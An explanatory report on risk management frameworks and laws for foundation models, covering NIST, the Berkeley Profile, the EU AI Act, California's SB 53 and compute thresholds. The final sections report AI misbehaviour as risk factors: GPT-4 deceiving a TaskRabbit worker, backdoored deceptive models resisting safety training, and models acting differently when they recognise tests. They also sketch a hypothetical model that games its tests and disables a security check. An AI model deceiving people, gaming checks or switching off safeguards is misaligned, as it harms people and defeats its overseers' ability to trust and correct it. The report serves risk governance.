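# Risk management frameworks for foundation models and their treatment of catastrophic and systemic risk

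## Foundation models, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that can serve many purposes. One company trains it, at great expense, and other people then adapt it to their own tasks. Examples include the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. A risk management framework for such models sets out how a developer should find the harms its model could cause, judge how serious they are, and act on them. Standards bodies, universities, governments and AI companies have published such frameworks since 2023, and most are voluntary. The terms "catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk" are both used for the gravest harms, but their meanings vary between documents.

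Much of the later guidance builds on the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote for AI of every kind. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted it for companies that develop foundation models. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* is known as the Berkeley Profile.

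### Why these models are hard to manage

Barrett and colleagues take their definition from a 2021 Stanford paper by Rishi Bommasani and others, which describes a foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. For a language model, broad data means a large part of the public internet. Training usually works by self-supervision, in which the model predicts a missing piece of text and the prediction is compared with the original, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Adaptation can mean fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) or just giving the model written instructions in a chat window. The EU's legal term, "general-purpose AI model", means nearly the same thing, except that Barrett and colleagues also include models used only for research. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time,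 and some laws identify them by the amount of computing used to train them.

The maker of a program that detects fractures in X-rays knows who will use it, on what images, and roughly how much harm a mistake would do. The developer of a foundation model knows very little of this. NIST points out that developers often have no information about how others will use their system, and that a company deploying someone else's model may not notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. The same model can end up in tax software and in a tool for chemists, even if the developer planned for neither use.

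The reach of a foundation model also creates risk, because many products can inherit the same fault from it. Suppose that a thousand products each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten products fail per day, and all thousand almost never fail on the same day. If the products all share one fault from the underlying model, they might instead all fail together on one day in a hundred and work on the other ninety-nine. The average is still ten failures per day, so the average failure rate would not reveal the problem. Barrett and colleagues warn of such "correlated robustness failures" across fields including critical infrastructure.

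Models can also develop capabilities that nobody planned. A developer chooses the data and the size of a training run, and finds out afterwards what the model can do. How surprising this is remains in dispute. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some apparently sudden abilities result from the choice of test. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers shows nothing for a long time and then a jump, where a finer measure would have shown steady improvement. The Berkeley authors accept this for some cases and therefore recommend testing smaller versions of a model for partial signs of a dangerous ability, while there is still time to respond. That seems right, though it helps only with abilities that someone has thought of measuring.

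For these reasons, they recommend assessing the risks of foundation models in more depth than those of narrower AI, over longer time horizons and at more points in the model's life.

### The model's lifecycle

A foundation model goes through planning, data collection, training, testing, use inside the company, release outside it, monitoring and withdrawal. It is convenient to divide this sequence at release. Everything before release, including internal use, is the development stage, and everything after it is the deployment stage.

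NIST groups the work slightly differently, into design (including data collection), development, deployment, and operation and monitoring, with testing throughout. It warns that a risk may be latent at one stage and grow later, so early and late measurements can differ and both be correct. NIST's grouping has no separate entry for a developer's use of its own unreleased model, but the guidance from Barrett and colleagues applies even to a model that only the developer's own staff will ever use, because anyone with access could misuse it.

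### The steps of risk management

The vocabulary for the work itself is older than AI. It comes from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, whose current edition dates from 2018. A companion standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 23894, keeps the same process and adds material particular to AI, such as a catalogue of risk sources and a mapping of the process onto an AI system's lifecycle. Before starting, an organisation settles the scope of the exercise and the criteria by which it will judge risks. It then goes through five steps. Take the worry that a model might help someone attack computer systems:

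1. Identify the risk, meaning what could go wrong and by what route. A user with little training might ask the model to find a flaw in widely used software and write code to exploit it.
2. Analyse it, which means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Testers could measure how often the model succeeds at such tasks, and specialists could estimate the damage.
3. Evaluate it, by comparing the result with the criteria set at the start and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.
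4. Treat it. The developer might train the model to refuse such requests, restrict access to vetted users, or not release the model at all.
5. Monitor it, by checking that the treatment works and that the circumstances have not changed.

ISO uses "risk assessment" to mean the first three steps together. The organisation also consults the people concerned and keeps records throughout. Some risk normally remains after treatment, and this is called residual risk.

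Voluntary guidance leaves the most to the developer at the evaluation step. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and says that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two companies could therefore follow the AI RMF and get identical test results, and one could release its model while the other did not.

Very rare but very large harms also complicate risk analysis. NIST treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. If the two are simply multiplied, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths comes to ten expected deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill ten people. Few people would want to manage those two risks the same way. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to weigh an impact's magnitude as well as its likelihood when setting priorities, especially when the harm would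 be irreversible or catastrophic.

### What counts as catastrophic, and what as systemic

The field has no single definition of catastrophic risk or systemic risk. Besides the AI RMF and the Berkeley Profile, two laws are relevant. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk.

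| Text | Term | Meaning | Numerical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI RMF, NIST | Catastrophic risk | No definition, but the presence of such a risk is a ground for halting development and deployment | None |
| Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues | Systemic or catastrophic risk | Very large harm to society, including lesser harms that accumulate or correlate across many people | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Systemic risk | A risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and able to spread at scale through the value chain | None |
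| SB 53, California Legislature | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its use or deployment, will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

In a single sentence on unacceptable risk, NIST recommends that work on a system stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This applies when significant impacts are imminent, severe harms are already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". The threshold is lowest for the gravest category, where the risk only has to be present. The recommendation is strong for a voluntary document, but it is loose because NIST never defines "catastrophic" and leaves the judgement to the organisation.

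The Berkeley paper comes closest to connecting systemic and catastrophic risk. It states that some risks to individuals or groups amount to catastrophic risks once they accumulate or correlate across enough people. "Systemic" is the natural word for that kind of harm, but the paper does not use it only in that sense and often mentions systemic and catastrophic consequences together.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly than its numerical thresholds alone would. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of a few listed things. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists these as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful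 human oversight, and escape from the developer's control. The definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and cases in which the model made no material contribution.

An invented case and two variations show how far the terms overlap. A frontier model acting without human supervision breaks into an electricity company's control system and destroys equipment worth $1.5 billion. This is a catastrophic harm under SB 53 because a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage through conduct on the law's list. The risk of it is very probably systemic under the AI Act as well, because it threatens public safety, depends on the abilities of the most advanced models, and exists wherever the model is available. If the damage were $600 million and nobody was hurt, the case would not meet SB 53's definition, but Article 3(65) of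 the AI Act has no monetary threshold. If the damage were still $1.5 billion but a human hacker had used the model as a tool, the attack would also appear to fall outside SB 53, based on Goodwin's summary of the list, because a person was overseeing the model.

In the second case, several hundred employers buy recruitment software from different suppliers, who all build on the same foundation model, and the model consistently marks down applicants from one ethnic group. SB 53 does not apply, however many people lose out, because the harm comes from many small rejections rather than a single incident and involves none of the conduct the law lists. But Barrett and colleagues name correlated bias across a large part of a group as a factor that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm. The AI Act could be read either way. The harm affects fundamental rights and spreads through the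 value chain, as Article 3(65) describes, but the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could have the same bias.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "systemic risks" in a third sense, for effects on the labour market and human autonomy. It classes biological weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, but all three are systemic risks in the EU's sense. The term is therefore ambiguous without a definition.

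### The voluntary documents

The main voluntary texts appeared within two and a half years of one another.

- January 2023: NIST released the AI RMF, which Congress had called for in a law of 2020.
- October 2023: the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.
- November 2023: the Berkeley group published version 1.0 of its Profile.
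- May 2024: at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of their own, with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable.
- July 2024: NIST released its Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and other content.
- January 2025: version 1.1 of the Berkeley Profile came out.
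- July 2025: the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the work of independent experts. Its Safety and Security chapter (the EU Code, for short) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

Many of today's company safety frameworks result from the Seoul promises. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

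The Berkeley Profile builds on *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which made proposals on catastrophic risk while NIST was still drafting the AI RMF. The Profile reuses parts of that paper, including its scale for rating how severe an impact would be. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders with a long-standing interest in extreme risks from AI, paid for the Profile. Its drafts went through workshops and public comment, and AI developers were among the participants.

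NIST's own Generative AI Profile has a different emphasis. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, reports that it suggests more than 200 actions under twelve kinds of risk. The twelve include invented facts, privacy, intellectual property, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not loss of control over an AI system. NIST said it had concentrated on risks with existing evidence, because outsiders can see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI is immature. Jessica Newman, one of the Berkeley Profile's lead authors, complained to Miller that NIST had ignored requests from several groups for a category on work and the labour market, a subject that has an entry in version 1.1 of the Berkeley Profile.

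### The four functions and the idea of a profile

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and organisational culture, and it runs through the other three. Map establishes what the system is for, who might use or misuse it, and what effects it could have. Measure covers testing and tracking risks, using numbers where they exist and qualitative judgement otherwise. Under Manage, the organisation decides which risks to deal with first, whether to go ahead with the system at all, and how to respond when something goes wrong.

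The functions are divided into categories and then into a total of 72 subcategories, which have labels such as "Map 5.1". Under Map 5.1, for instance, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, and under Manage 1.1 it decides whether development or deployment should proceed.

The functions match the ISO steps only roughly. Map is mostly risk identification, but Map 5.1 is part of analysis. Map 1.5 covers the organisation's risk tolerance, which ISO would have the organisation set at the outset as part of its risk criteria. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and need not be taken in order. It expects most users to set up Govern first, continue to Map, and then move back and forth between the functions.

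A profile is a version of the AI RMF for a particular setting. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples of use-case profiles. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models. An organisation can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, then work to close the gap between them. NIST prescribes no template, and anyone may write a profile.

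Barrett and colleagues describe their document as a cross-sectoral target profile. It goes through NIST's subcategories, keeping their numbering, and adds guidance for foundation models where the general text isn't detailed enough. They expect every user to take nine minimum steps, which include setting thresholds for unacceptable risk and checking whether the model could lead to catastrophic impacts. The document uses "should" for recommendations and "can" for mere possibilities.

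### Where the AI RMF and the Berkeley Profile stand now

NIST is rewriting the AI RMF ahead of the formal review it had planned to hold by 2028. According to a notice at the top of the online *Executive Summary*, the White House directed the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In version 1.0, this most clearly affects Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity. The listed deletions do not include the sentence about halting work when catastrophic risks are present, but NIST is not obliged to keep it.

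In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other industry associations urged the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) quotes their letter as referring to "targeted modifications" in preparation, which suggests that they expected a limited revision. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress, and none appears to have come out since, so version 1.0 remains in use. NIST has meanwhile continued to produce supplements, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

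The Berkeley Profile also seems not to have been updated since version 1.1. CITRIS, a University of California institute that took part in the project, introduced that version as the first annual update in *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. Some of the same researchers instead published a separate document on AI agents, systems that take actions with little supervision. It is 67 pages long, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The researchers had postponed that subject in version 1.1 on the grounds that too little was known about agents in practice.

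The fullest voluntary guidance written specifically for foundation model developers is now almost two years old, and parts of it are out of date. It cites the 2023 executive order on AI as a source of reporting duties, but President Trump has since revoked that order. It also predates the final EU Code, and its examples of frontier models date from August 2024. Most of the advice does not depend on these details, but the cross-references rely on NIST's numbering and will need updating if the revised AI RMF drops or renumbers categories.

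## Which frameworks and laws apply to a given model

A developer has to find out which frameworks and laws apply to its model before assessing any risk. Most voluntary frameworks have no minimum model size, but the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois each set one, measured by the amount of computing used in training.

A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to train a language model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text, each a little shorter than a word on average). It will sell access to the model in Europe and the United States. Whether a given law applies to this model can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

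### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation that suits most large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every token:

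training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations a model performs per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

If the example model is dense, its training compute is 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the three US states' threshold of 10^26. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold, so only the EU rule applies.

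Estimating training compute from the total parameter count can give too high a figure, because many large models are "sparse", meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, its training compute would be about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the state laws would not apply.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. In one case, the Commission assumes H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation. On those assumptions, the example model would need 50,000 chips running for about twelve weeks. The guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Reducing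 the example model's estimate of 1.8 × 10^26 by 30 percent gives 1.26 × 10^26, which is still above both thresholds.

### What counts towards the total

After the first large training run, developers now usually continue training the model for a long time through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. All four laws count the operations used in this later training. Under the text of California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.08 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model under state law, even though its number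 of parameters had not changed.

The Commission gives more detail than the state laws on which computing a developer must count. Its general rule is to include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The developer may leave out safety testing, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of separate reward models that score the main model's answers.

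The compute count may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a second company trains a model of 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and pays to have the example model generate 1 trillion of them. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text adds about 2 × 10^24, since prediction takes only 2 operations per parameter for each token. The total of 4.7 × 10^24 is less than half the EU threshold, even though some of the small model's ability comes from a training run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

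### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities at least match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. There is no revenue test, and a company based outside the EU is covered if it places the model on the EU market. Selling access over the internet or offering the weights for download counts as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model used only internally can also count as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

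The Commission uses a second, much lower threshold to help judge whether a model is general-purpose. Training with 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, indicates that it is, but is not conclusive. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will cross it. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before training starts. The example company would have to notify the Commission while still planning the model, giving its estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated the figure.

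The developer can contest the classification in the same notification, but it bears the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It can support its case with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. Safeguards do not count, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents the risk they are meant to reduce. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

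The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, as the guidelines acknowledge, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The provider of a model at 4.8 × 10^25 may therefore have a reasonable argument that the model is no longer close to the most advanced, and that argument gets stronger each year. The example company's case is weaker because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 1.8 × 10^26 is 18 times the threshold.

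The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

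### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and frontier developers in nearly the same way. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who trains one. In California and Illinois, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training, so those states' laws can apply to a model the company never releases.

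A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The example company, with $2 billion in revenue, is in this group. A start-up that trained the same model with investors' money and earned $50 million would be a frontier developer but not a large one. If the start-up were a subsidiary, its parent's revenue would count towards the threshold too.

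New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version identified large developers by computing. The amendment substituted California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. That looks like a concession to companies with large computing budgets and small sales, even though small sales don't make their models less capable.

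The New York law covers models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. In practice, a company's location matters little under any of the three laws. They cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which means practically every major one, according to a comparison on the legal site Mondaq.

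| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Presumption above 10^25; designation possible below it | None | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
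| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | More duties above $500 million | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

SB 53 is the only one of the state laws already in force, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that some of the Illinois duties, including filing a disclosure statement with the state and protecting whistleblowers, begin in 2027, while the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. If the example company started training in January 2027, all four laws would apply to it from the first day, except for the Illinois duties that begin in 2028.

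No federal statute sets comparable duties. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that work with foundation models adapt an existing one. In the EU, such a company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

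A third of the example model's training compute is 6 × 10^25 operations. A software firm that fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens of medical text would use 6 × 10^21, or one ten-thousandth of that threshold. It would need to train on 10 trillion tokens to cross it. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without much regulation.

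The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. If one does and the original was a model with systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new version is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

A weakness of the one-third test is that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, yet may change the risk more than training it on ten trillion tokens of ordinary text would. The guidelines offer the fraction only as an indication, so the Commission could still treat whoever does this fine-tuning as a provider, but a company that looked only at the number would conclude that it had no obligations.

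The American laws have no one-third rule, and their wording can leave it unclear whether they cover a company that modifies another developer's model. For example, a company might take a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 operations and add 6 × 10^25 of its own. In the EU, it is clearly over the one-third line. In California, the combined total makes the result a frontier model, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 6 × 10^25. But the statute also counts the original run toward the total. Either reading is possible, and a careful company would assume that the law applies.

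### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters fixed by training, so that anyone can download and run it. The AI Act does not require developers of open-source models to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies building on the model, or to appoint an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

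The relief does not cover models with systemic risk. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 6.3 × 10^24 operations, could qualify. Meta's Llama 3 405B could not, because its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to an estimate by Austria's regulator reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Whether a model below the threshold qualifies as open depends on its licence and on how the developer offers it. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if it is available only on the developer's own website and visitors have to pay or see advertisements. Many models that people call "open" would fail one of these conditions.

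A developer can also try to stay out of the EU by clearly excluding the use of its model there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. But a developer that uploads its model to someone else's public repository remains the provider.

The definitions in SB 53 and the Illinois law make no exception for open weights. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing the weights well.

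### Models outside the laws

The voluntary documents apply according to what an organisation does, and the Berkeley Profile covers even research models and unreleased ones. For example, a university's research model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would take 9.6 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below every legal compute threshold. The AI Act's definition also excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The university could still follow all of the Berkeley Profile.

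The EU Code is a partial exception because it is tied to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, but developers of smaller models may also sign it. Each company decides which models its safety framework covers, subject now to the state laws.

All four laws apply to the example company, and so does the voluntary guidance. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has legal duties only in the EU, but the Berkeley Profile's advice about dangerous capabilities is the same for both, and both have the same practical reasons to look for those capabilities.

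### Whether compute is a reasonable test

Training compute doesn't directly measure the danger that the laws are concerned with, and the Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". Digital Magazin argues that an efficient model can acquire more dangerous capabilities with less compute than an inefficient model just above the threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations and leaves it below the threshold for general-purpose models. Another model has only 600 million parameters but is above that threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens. These totals can't be used to tell which model is more capable. Distillation makes the problem worse, as does the compute a model uses while answering, which can improve its results on hard problems but isn't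 included in the totals.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The best argument for compute is that a developer knows the figure before training ends, and usually before it begins. Developers can't test a model until it exists, though they can forecast its test results from smaller models. The Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a developer contests a model's classification, but experts can disagree about a forecast much more easily than about the number of chips in a building. Compute is also easy to estimate, and outsiders can check it at least roughly. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology is to consider these same qualities (early knowledge, simplicity and outside verification) when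 it recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must look for dangerous capabilities, but it does not justify treating a model below the threshold as safe. The EU's version is better on this point because a developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can include a model below the threshold. SB 53 gives state officials no such power over individual models. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model even if it could give expert help with a biological weapon.

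The compute thresholds are also likely to cover more models over time, though at different rates. Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The EU threshold is lower and dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. A review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would spare developers of ordinary models much paperwork, but the Commission would then have to identify dangerous models below it individually.

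## Assigning risks to the stages of a model's life

Once the example company knows which documents apply to its model, it has to work out when each risk could cause harm. This determines how early it must look for the risk and have working safeguards. A model can't disrupt the labour market until employers are using it, so the company has some time to prepare for that. But an agent could attack other people's computers during a test, before the model has any customers.

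The same risk can belong to several stages of a model's life. A bias may enter a model with its training data, become measurable when training ends, and hurt people only a year later, when employers start using the model. In the Berkeley Profile, Barrett and colleagues sort risks by when the harm could happen. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) want developers to match each risk to the stage at which somebody can determine it. They argue that different people work on the data, the model and the product, so the people who know the data best should assess it before they move on. A company needs to know both times, because safeguards must be in place by the time harm is possible, and checks have to start well before then.

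### The two lists in the Berkeley Profile

Under Map 5.1, the AI RMF subcategory on the likelihood and magnitude of impacts, Barrett and colleagues list factors that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm. One list covers deployment, and the other covers factors relevant to either development or deployment. There is no list for development alone, which makes sense because almost anything a model can do inside a company it can also do outside.

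They leave most of the reasons for the split unstated. But nearly all the deployment factors depend on something that usually comes only with release, such as large numbers of users or a connection to other people's systems:

- Correlated bias across many people or a large part of a group, which could lead to systematic discrimination, exclusion or violence. The damage comes from the same bias affecting thousands of real decisions.
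- Damage to public trust or democratic processes, for example through large-scale manipulation with false images and text. The material has to reach the public first.
- Correlated robustness failures in several high-stakes fields at once. Operators in those fields must already have built on the model.
- High-impact misuse, such as help with cyberweapons or biological weapons. Release gives outsiders access to the model.
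- Large harms from mis-specified objectives or mis-generalised goals. An objective is mis-specified if it leaves out part of what the designers wanted, as when a short-term measure stands in for a long-term aim. A goal is mis-generalised if the model learns it in training and then pursues it where it no longer fits.
- Direct physical harm, for example through control of a robot. Someone has to connect the model to machinery.
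- Labour market disruption, if AI automates jobs faster than good new ones appear. This depends on widespread adoption by employers.

The second list begins with the ability to manipulate or deceive people into harmful actions. The best reason for including development here is an incident in the testing of GPT-4. The model got a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by telling him that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given the model the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and had told it to use a TaskRabbit worker, but had not told it to lie. The harm was trivial, but the model deceived a member of the public before it was released. Barrett and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hidden triggers for deceptive behaviour and then could not remove the behaviour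 with standard safety training.

The next factor is a system's potential to recursively improve itself by modifying its own algorithms or architecture. Barrett and colleagues (2022) gave the examples of a system that edits its own training code and one that searches automatically for better network designs. They warned of unexpected capabilities and failures of safety controls. This factor seems to belong more to development than to deployment, because the training code, chips and weights are all inside the company. It has also become much less hypothetical. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the programming, mathematical and research abilities of today's frontier systems make it plausible, and notes that AI companies are starting to pursue it. Conitzer thinks there isn't yet even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

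The second list also includes adaptive models, which may be difficult to control in real time. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated in a coordinated attack in 2016. Tay was already public when this happened, but a model that keeps learning can change wherever people use it, including inside the company.

Agentic systems choose or take actions in pursuit of a goal. Barrett and colleagues take four marks of agency from a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and others: underspecification (people set a goal without saying how to reach it), directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. They wrote in January 2025 that developers typically do not create basic language models as agents, but that reinforcement learning or added software can make them partly agentic. That description is out of date for frontier developers, who should now assume that their models will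 act as agents both in testing and when customers use them. PPC Land reports that the same Berkeley group has since argued, in the 2026 document on agents, that methods designed around models alone cannot deal adequately with the risks of agents.

The last factor is situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is an AI and to tell a test from real use. It is a risk in itself, and it also weakens any plan that relies on tests before release. A model that recognises a test could behave well until release and differently afterwards, and evidence from development would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

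Barrett and colleagues expect a greater impact when more of the factors are present, especially if the factors might compound in unpredictable ways. Version 1.1 has no scoring system, but they say a future version may include one.

### Doubtful placements

The placement of mis-specified goals is the hardest to accept, because a faulty goal comes from training, and a model that can act may pursue it inside the company. Some of the risks the entry covers do require deployment. In one example, a social media recommendation system learns to hold people's attention by showing them extremist content. In another, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's "Production Web" scenario, systems from many developers together cause harm for which nobody takes responsibility.

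Suppose the example company rewards its model during training whenever a program passes its tests. The model may learn to make tests pass instead of fixing programs. If staff then use the unreleased model to maintain the company's own software, it might switch off a security check that keeps failing. Barrett and colleagues partly concede this in their second list, where they describe agentic systems as particularly risky if nobody can adequately prevent or detect mis-specified objectives and mis-generalised goals. A developer should treat this factor as relevant to both stages for any model that can act.

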